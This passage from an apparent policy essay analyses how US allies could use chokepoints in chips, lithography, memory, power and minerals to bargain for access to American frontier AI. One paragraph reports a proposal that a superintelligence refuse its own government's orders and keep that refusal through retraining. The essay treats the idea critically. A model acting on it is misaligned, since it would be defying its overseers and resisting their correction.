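A threat by the allies to side with China seems hard to make credible, at least for now. Belfield doubted that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten even to build AI without the United States, because they rely on American protection against China, and a threat to side with China would be harder still to believe. American export law also covers many of the machines and chips that the allies would be selling under this plan, so their companies could lose American parts and software. The plan also assumes that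 China would share its best models with countries that had just switched sides and might do so again. The allies can already download Chinese open-weight models without a deal with Beijing, which gives them a modest version of this alternative.

Davidson also worries that the United States might stop keeping its side of a bargain once it had superintelligence, because it might no longer need its allies' chips or support. He proposes giving allies "kill switches" on American data centres, meaning the ability to destroy them if the United States withdrew access. This would make the American promise easier to believe, since breaking it could mean losing the data centres. However, an attack on them could start a war with a nuclear power and would destroy the service that the allies wanted. Washington would therefore have good reason to refuse the arrangement and to doubt that anyone would use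 the switches.

As a last resort, allies would demand that the superintelligence itself refuse to help the United States crush them. Davidson himself raises the main objections. To be binding, the arrangement would have to survive retraining, new laws and even a military attack on the data centres, so the US government would be permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Allies would also struggle to check that it had done so, which he compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

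His more practical advice is to bargain early, because he expects the allies to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. The advice holds even if his forecast is wrong, because an ally that signs a supply contract while developers are short of electricity will probably get better terms than one that waits until they have enough.

### Leicht's "coercion shield"

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advised countries to gain leverage by finding a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and building their economic and foreign policy around it. He then saw Pax Silica as a sign that American alliances were moving from shared values to mutual technological leverage. As he describes it in *Forging a Pax Silica*, the United States would trade software and AI infrastructure for allied chip manufacturing, minerals and advanced production.

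In *The Moonshot*, Leicht uses chokepoints for the narrower purpose of protecting his proposed joint laboratory's supply of American chips. If the US government blocked exports of those chips, the laboratory's members would restrict supplies that American companies need to build advanced AI, such as chip-printing machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips. He calls this threat a coercion shield.

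He thinks it would work better than the usual chokepoint proposals, because the whole coalition would take part and because it would put pressure on Nvidia as well as the government. Nvidia cannot make chips without these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to argue for letting the exports continue, and it has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. The members would also be asking for very little, since they would only want Washington to let them keep buying a product, not to change how it runs its own AI industry.

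A Small request makes the threat more believable, but the United States may have more reason to refuse it as the laboratory improves. Suppose an embargo would do the United States 10 units of harm. While American officials dismiss the laboratory as a European vanity project, stopping it might be worth only 3 units to them, so they would allow the chip exports. If it came close to the frontier, stopping it might be worth 30. The threat would then stop protecting the chip supply just as the project began to succeed. Leicht recognizes this danger and expects that intelligence agencies might lobby to end the exports at that point. By then the laboratory would at least have many of its chips.

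He also points out that the United States might export chips to China while refusing them to its allies. American officials fear that cutting China off would push it to make better chips of its own. They have less reason to fear this from Europe, which has a worse outside option in the bargaining model.

Protecting the laboratory would also take leverage that allies could otherwise use to secure access to American models. This is a serious drawback, since Leicht himself thinks the project is unlikely to happen. If a coalition has only one threat strong enough to sway Washington, it could ask instead for guaranteed notice before a cut-off, which would be a smaller concession and would help every user within the year.

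In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that its dismissal of cheaper projects could become a case for doing nothing. The bargaining model supports this warning, because each improvement in an ally's fallback slightly improves the terms the ally can get, even if the fallback never reaches the frontier. Leicht would be right only if a second-best model were worth almost nothing.

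### The dispute over industrial AI

By October 2026 Leicht was making a different proposal in his essay "The Alliance Engine". According to Caffarra, who strongly opposes it, he wants European manufacturers to combine their data and expertise with American frontier models. Governments would encourage joint ventures with American laboratories through subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. Europe would capture a share of the growth and, in a phrase she quotes, "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". Neither side could take all the gains, because each would need the other.

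A developer might be reluctant to lose its largest industrial customers, and Leicht's plan would give Europe something harder to replace than land for data centres. Caffarra replies that the plan ignores who would control the combined system, and she calls it more dependency, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory".

Caffarra (2026) sets out the economics more fully in a second article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. She argues that profits go to whichever side has more bargaining power, which depends on outside options, and that a manufacturer loses its outside options once it has built its factory around one model. To be useful, the model would also have to take in trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and margins, and a developer that could see a customer's margins would know how much it could charge.

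Her argument works even if the developer never breaks a contract. A German toolmaker, for example, might gain €10 million a year from an integrated American model, before paying for it, while a rival developer's service would leave it €6 million better off. If the American company has no other use for the capacity, the two companies split the remaining €4 million evenly, and the toolmaker keeps €8 million. Three years later, its machines, software and staff all depend on the American model, and the cost of switching has reduced the value of the rival's offer to €2 million. When the contract comes up for renewal, the companies split €8 million instead of €4 million, so the toolmaker keeps only €6 million and pays €2 million a year more for the same service.

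Leicht could answer that the developer also depends on this factory, having spent years fitting its model to it. That is true of a joint venture between two large companies, but less convincing for a developer with thousands of industrial customers, which would barely notice losing one. Caffarra makes this point with app stores. There are two stores and two million apps, so app makers have little say over the terms, even though the stores could not exist without apps. European manufacturers would do better if they bargained together or kept the right to take their data and software to another supplier.

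Davidson is more hopeful about how the value will be split. He argues that companies which produce general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the value, because customers also need factories, skilled workers and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States. Competition among developers might also lower prices. His difference with Caffarra comes down largely to switching costs, because competition protects a manufacturer much less if changing suppliers takes three years rather than a month.

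Courts regularly enforce long commercial contracts, so Caffarra overstates the problem when she says that contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term. A five-year price limit would have protected the toolmaker until it expired. Her claim is stronger for circumstances that the parties did not foresee, such as a new model that the old terms do not cover.

She also argues that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have greatly narrowed the gap with the American frontier. This supports her case against accepting access on whatever terms are offered, but it weakens her warning about lock-in. If a good open model is available, the toolmaker can switch to it as soon as it has adapted its software. It could protect itself by testing the open model every year while still using the American one.

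She proposes that Europe build its own "stack", the data centres, software and models that AI needs. She does not dispute that Europe needs more compute, but asks why American cloud companies should build it. European ownership would make it easier to switch models after a cut-off, but Europe would still depend on Nvidia's chips. The choice is also less stark than the two writers suggest, because a manufacturer could use an American model on a European company's machines, with an open model ready to replace it.

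### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of this leverage depends on how AI develops. In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues set out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. They named the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, and think the world could move from one to another.

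In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the leading developers are far ahead of the rest. More compute brings dramatic gains, and these developers learn to stop others from training weaker models on their models' answers. The United States pulls away from China and has both the ability and a reason to restrict access to its best systems. Allies may lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public gets much less. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is a position in the supply chain that they can use to keep their access, or some other interdependence that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

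They recommend looking for chokepoints in almost every scenario, and say chokepoints are most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty, since Taiwan would be worse off if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

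The bargaining model helps explain why the gap matters so much. If cheap models can do nearly everything, the ally's outside option might be worth 60 instead of 20. With the supplier's still at 30, the ally would receive 65 and could worry less about American approval. If the gap were so large that the ally's outside option was worth only 5, it would receive 37.5. It would have far more reason to look for a chokepoint, because its own models would give it so little leverage.

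Fast progress makes a stored model lose value sooner, so the ally cannot hold out for long. If an embargo takes 18 months to hurt, the United States might already have gained the lead it wanted. But any interruption in chip supplies would hurt the United States more during a race with China. The case for chokepoints is therefore strongest for supplies that chipmakers use up every week, and weaker for machines they buy every few years.

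Few countries have such a position, and creating one is slow. Chatham House also recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain, but it describes its advice as being for the intermediate and long term. Taiwan's success took decades. A country that starts now could not expect to have a chokepoint in time for the next sudden cut-off, so in the meantime it would have to rely on a fallback model or on partners that already have something to withhold.

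## What each democracy could offer or withhold at the end of 2026

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have the strongest bargaining positions, because American AI companies cannot get new chips without them. Other democracies can offer electricity, minerals, skilled testers or a large market, most of which the United States could replace more easily. A government's bargaining position also depends heavily on whether it can lawfully withhold what it supplies and on what it needs from Washington.

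### Lithography in the Netherlands and Germany

The most advanced chips have patterns so fine that chipmakers print them with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes machines that can do this, and it sold roughly 50 a year between 2023 and 2025. In each machine, a laser strikes tens of thousands of tin droplets a second to produce the light, which mirrors guide onto the chip. The German companies Trumpf and Zeiss make the laser and the mirrors, respectively, and ASML has no other supplier for the mirrors.

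The Dutch government licenses exports of the finished chipmaking machines. Germany has less say because EU rules let most parts for them enter the Netherlands without a licence. Rivals are years away. Substrate, an American start-up, hopes to make chips with X-rays by 2028, and a Chinese team has reportedly built a prototype that might produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

But Washington also has strong leverage over ASML. American national laboratories did much of the early research on extreme-ultraviolet lithography. To join that work in the late 1990s, ASML reportedly promised to do research in the United States and to buy 55% of the parts for machines sold there from American suppliers. In 2013 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company that makes the light source, so an essential part of the machine comes from a business subject to American law. The US rule on foreign chipmaking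 machines exempts the Netherlands, but Washington could end the exemption. The United States could therefore stop ASML's production at least as easily as the Dutch could stop its exports.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025. Taiwan's government can restrict the transfer of TSMC's newest production methods abroad, but it would be very unlikely to use that power against the United States. The United States supplies most of Taiwan's weapons and might defend it against China, though American law does not require it to. Taiwan also stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so it would need outside help quickly in a blockade.

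TSMC is building factories in Arizona that will give the United States an alternative to chips made in Taiwan. It began producing chips there in late 2024 and plans to spend $165 billion. Its chief executive expects Arizona to have about 30% of the company's most advanced capacity once the factories are complete. Taiwan would still make most of TSMC's most advanced chips, but the United States would be less vulnerable to losing that supply. Taiwan would therefore do better to ask for guaranteed access to models while it is still negotiating over these investments.

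### South Korean memory and Japanese materials

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung earned about four-fifths of the revenue from this memory in 2025. Micron, an American company, earned most of the rest and is expanding, but a new memory factory takes two to three years to build.

South Korea's government must approve exports of important chip technology, but it does not normally choose who may buy finished memory. It would probably need emergency powers to stop sales, and the two companies would lose their best customers. South Korea also relies on about 28,500 American troops to help deter North Korea.

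Japanese companies make around 90% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers spread on silicon before printing a pattern. Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that apply them. Photoresists last only months, which limits stockpiling. The Japanese government can hold up shipments through export licences.

Japan has tried withholding chipmaking chemicals before. It restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Korean factories kept running. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, some of its companies had lost a good deal of Korean business.

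Japan relies on the United States for its defence and for AI chips. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese project that is developing models for robots and industrial machines with money from 44 companies and organisations. The project is meant to make Japan more independent, but its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Rubin chips from the American company Nvidia.

Brookings prefers to make each side's dependence on the other more visible, so that both have a reason for restraint. It would not use any of these supplies to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. Making the dependence visible could work if allies reminded American officials of it before a crisis.

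### Electricity in France, Norway and Canada

France's nuclear plants give it a large surplus of electricity. In 2025 it exported about 90 terawatt-hours more than it imported, equal to about 10 gigawatts running all year and nearly twice what Leicht's proposed laboratory would use. The state owns EDF, which runs the plants, so the government has considerable influence over new supply contracts. France also has its own nuclear weapons, which makes it less vulnerable to American security pressure than most allies. It could fall back on Mistral's models if it lost access to American ones, but withholding them would give it little leverage over the United States.

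Norway had a surplus of about 2 gigawatts on the same measure in 2024. Its power comes mostly from hydroelectric dams, so the surplus shrinks in dry years. Public bodies own most of the dams, and the state owns the main grid company. Norway borders Russia and relies heavily on NATO, which limits how far it could press the US government.

Canada has abundant hydropower and land as well, but its provinces control most of the electricity industry. In March 2025 Ontario put a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to three American states. President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after imposing it. Canada cannot easily win that kind of dispute because it sends most of its exports to the United States.

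Canada has more influence over new data centres than over existing exports, though American companies have much more money to build data centres than its government does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* compares the C$13 billion that Meta has committed to a single data centre in Alberta with C$2 billion of federal spending on computing power. If Canada demanded too much, companies could go to Norway or build gas-fired power plants in the United States. Canada's main advantage is that it may be able to connect a site to the grid sooner.

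### The EU's market

The EU can set conditions for selling to about 450 million people. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can examine a general-purpose model and order its provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The Commission can demand safer models or better information from developers, but it cannot force a developer to sell. If the US government barred American companies from serving Europe, the EU could put little pressure on them by threatening to exclude them from its market.

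A separate law, adopted in 2023, allows the EU to restrict trade, investment and public contracts in response to economic coercion. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it was coercion. The June ban lasted 18 days, much less time than this process can take. Retaliation would also hurt Europe, which gets more than half its liquefied natural gas from the United States and announced in 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

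### Australia and managed dependence

Australia's strongest assets are its minerals, its land and its close alliance with the United States. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) argues that Australia should accept its dependence on American AI and bargain over the terms.

Her report points out that data centres on Australian soil give the country less control than they seem to. Amazon will run the A$2 billion cloud platform for the government's top-secret data, due in 2027, and there is no alternative at that level of secrecy. OpenAI's A$7 billion partnership with NEXTDC puts OpenAI's models in a building owned by an Australian company, but the models run through Microsoft's cloud.

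Merchant wants Australians to get models as capable as those available to Americans, along with reliable computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She proposes three sets of agreements:

- The US government would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, much as it already does for many defence goods. The agreement would stand alone, so that Washington could not suspend it over an unrelated trade dispute, as it did with Britain's.
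- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would promise timely releases, versions for classified networks and a price ceiling for Australian customers.
- American cloud companies would guarantee capacity and prices for sensitive uses in return for planning approvals and grid connections.

In return, Merchant would have Australia invest in what the United States needs. She rules out threats to withhold it, since Australian assets are valuable to Washington partly because Australia is reliable. She calls this approach "cooperative leverage" and compares it to AUKUS, through which Australia gained advanced defence technology as a trusted partner.

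Minerals are the most developed part of her case. She measures Australia's share of projected supply from outside China because China dominates the processing that turns ore into usable material.

| Processed mineral | Australia's projected share of supply outside China |
|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium, for magnets | 68% in 2030 |
| Dysprosium and terbium, for heat-resistant magnets | 40% in 2030 |
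| Gallium, for some specialised chips | 32% in 2028–29, or 55% with a second plant |
| Lithium, for batteries | 14% in 2030 |

Merchant considers only the first pair scarce enough to give Australia leverage so far, and recommends the second gallium plant, at Pinjarra in Western Australia. Her projections mostly assume that companies open every announced plant on time and run it at full capacity. The 68% also includes Australian-owned production abroad. Lynas, the largest Australian producer, refines much of its output in Malaysia, where the government has a say over it.

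Gallium looks like an even weaker bargaining asset. Alcoa, an American company, runs the refineries, and the US government is already backing the first plant. AI processors are mainly silicon, and the United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. A 100-tonne stockpile would last five years and cost just $200 million, even at $2,000 a kilogram.

Merchant sees a larger opportunity for Australia in hosting data centres that train American frontier models. Australia is one of several sites for inference in the region, and American cloud companies have announced about $36 billion of investment in India, $18 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. Training requires more trust in the host country than inference does, because an unfinished model may develop dangerous abilities or attract spies. Australia already hosts the Pine Gap intelligence base and has mandatory security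 rules for data centres. It could also offer a faster grid connection than Virginia, where Merchant puts the wait at four to seven years. Canada is Australia's closest rival for hosting training.

She would also narrow the work of Australia's AI Safety Institute to national security. With only A$7.5 million a year, the institute cannot match its British counterpart, but it could draw on the cyber specialists in Australia's signals intelligence agency, which is getting A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand. Australia could then lead joint testing by the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

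In the bargaining model, an asset improves Australia's terms only if the United States would lose it without an agreement, which is a problem for cooperative leverage. If Australia promises to supply minerals in any case, Washington can withhold an AI model and still get them. Merchant answers that public agreements and shared investments make a cut-off politically damaging, but the June ban suggests that the risk of such damage does not always deter the US government. Her approach should work better for projects that Australia has not yet approved, where it can set conditions of the kind Wroe proposed.

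Two months earlier, *The Strategist*, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, had published a more basic objection, *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026). The article responds to a different report, in which the Tech Policy Design Institute recommended influence and partnerships over direct control. It argues that a capability is not sovereign if Australia has to negotiate for it. Access to Fable and Mythos disappeared all at once, leaving no time to bargain. The article argues that Australia's minerals and land are valuable but do not oblige the owners of frontier models to share those models. It concludes that "managed dependency is not enough" for the most important systems, which Australia should control itself.

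Part of that objection doesn't apply to Merchant, who rejects the threats that the article expects bargaining to involve. But the objection does expose the main gap in her plan, which offers little protection if Washington breaks its promise. Like Leicht, she dismisses domestic models as too far behind to replace frontier models. *The Strategist* doesn't specify which capabilities Australia should control or estimate what they would cost. Australia could follow Merchant's plan for most uses and run its own fallback for a few, starting with the top-secret work that now depends entirely on Amazon.

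### Britain's testers and the search for partners

Britain's most distinctive asset is its AI Security Institute. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the minister for AI's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Its annual budget of £66 million is about 12 times that of its Canadian counterpart and nearly 18 times that of Australia's.

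The British government controls the institute but not the models it tests. The institute lost early access to some of them in September. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that Washington reversed its decision in October. The United States could do without British testers, though it would lose some expertise. It has its own testing centre, and ten governments now belong to an international network for evaluating AI.

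Britain's intelligence agencies would be harder to replace, but Britain also depends on the United States for intelligence and for the missiles its nuclear submarines carry. Neither government is likely to risk this relationship over access to a commercial model. Britain's AI researchers are another strength, but many work for American companies and the government cannot stop them from moving.

*Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR in November 2026, describes a debate between two camps. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms available. The other would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build British technology that other countries need. IPPR thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone, even after ambitious reform. It recommends that Britain and other middle powers work together to manage their dependence on American frontier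 models, since their combined capabilities could make the group indispensable.

This is more realistic than expecting Britain to build the next ASML, but Britain would need to persuade countries with stronger assets to share them. The Netherlands would take a considerable risk if it used ASML to help Britain, and would want something in return. Britain could offer its testers' findings, defence cooperation and a commitment to buy computing power jointly.

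Chatham House argued in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain has begun to cooperate on testing. In April its technology secretary said it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which followed in October, the two countries will share information on the risks of frontier models and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. That could help Canada learn about a dangerous model but would not help either country get access to frontier models.

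Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use the presidency to lead on global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, and says this requires support from the United States and China. Britain may be reluctant to organise a coalition to bargain with Washington while seeking American support on safety.

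### Specialise, align, share or hedge

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, February 2026) sets out a broader choice of strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capabilities with others or hedge by using several suppliers.

Chatham House advises a country that specialises to choose one or two strengths and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It also says the government should be able to block foreign takeovers of important companies, and cites Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for over $500 million as a warning. Specialising suits the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which already have such strengths. A country starting now would have to guess which component AI developers will need in ten years.

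Aligning with a superpower is quicker. The paper's example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy resources to secure American data centres and access to advanced models. The paper advises aligned countries to write down what each side owes and when either may suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough technical skill to be able to leave. This is close to Merchant's plan but gives more attention to how a country would leave. However, Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

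The strategies also conflict with one another. Japan hedges by using American models and chips while developing its own models, which requires skilled buyers and systems that work with several suppliers. EU members share supercomputers and regulation, but Chatham House notes that most still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. A government fully aligned with Washington may find it harder to join a group that bargains with Washington.

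### Carney's middle-power coalition

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has become the best-known advocate of sharing. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, cited in the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*, he said the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition" and called for closer coordination among middle powers. He favours "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries work together on different problems, so no country has to join a single permanent bloc.

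On AI, this means building Canadian capacity, passing laws against specific harms and forming coalitions on particular issues. Canada committed $2.3 billion to an AI strategy in June and aims to have a national supercomputer by 2031 (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). Canada has since promoted an AI alliance with Germany and renewed its testing partnership with Britain. Both projects are useful, but neither commits the two countries involved to respond together if Washington cuts off one country's access.

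Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that coordination fell behind Carney's words within weeks. It cites the attack on Iran in February, which the United States and Israel launched without consulting NATO allies. One military crisis is a hard test for a new coalition, but AI cut-offs could come just as suddenly.

Washington may also discourage such groups. Brookings discusses a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It was probably aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it.

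### Which assets gain from pooling

The times in the table are rough estimates of how long the United States would need to replace most of what the country supplies.

| Country | Main asset | Who could withhold it | Time to a substitute | Main dependence on Washington | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | All extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Mainly the Dutch government | 5 years or more | American parts, NATO | High |
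| Taiwan | 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Government and TSMC | 5 years or more; partly under way | Defence against China | High, but unlikely to join |
| South Korea | About 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Companies; government in an emergency | 2–3 years | Troops, chipmaking equipment | High |
| Japan | About 90% of advanced photoresists | Government, through licences | 2–4 years | Troops, AI chips | High |
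| France | About 10 GW of surplus power; Mistral | Government and EDF | 2–3 years for the power | AI chips | Moderate |
| Norway | About 2 GW of surplus power | Government and public power companies | 2–3 years | NATO | Moderate |
| Canada | Hydropower and land | Mostly the provinces | 2–3 years | Trade, continental defence | Moderate |
| Australia | 68% of two magnet metals outside China (projected for 2030) | Government and mining companies | 3–5 years | Defence, intelligence | Moderate |
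| Britain | More than 100 AI testers | Government | 1–2 years | Intelligence, missiles | High for testing |
| EU | Market of 450 million people | Commission and member states | No equal market | Gas, weapons, AI chips | Already pooled |

Chip supplies would gain the most leverage from being pooled. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands withheld supplies together, the United States would have to replace machines, materials and memory at the same time. A joint embargo is unlikely. The three countries could more plausibly agree not to sign separate access deals and jointly ask for six months' notice before their access to frontier AI is cut off.

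Joint purchasing and testing would be safer places to start. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could require the same notice period and exit rights in every government AI contract. A developer could reject those terms much more easily if only Canada required them than if all four did. Shared testing would give developers a reason to cooperate, because they would not have to repeat the same tests for each government.

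Countries with spare electricity could agree on shared conditions for new data centres, but each would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Coordination would help mineral producers less, because Washington is already helping to pay for new mines and refineries. It would help intelligence partners very little, because each shares secrets only with countries it trusts.
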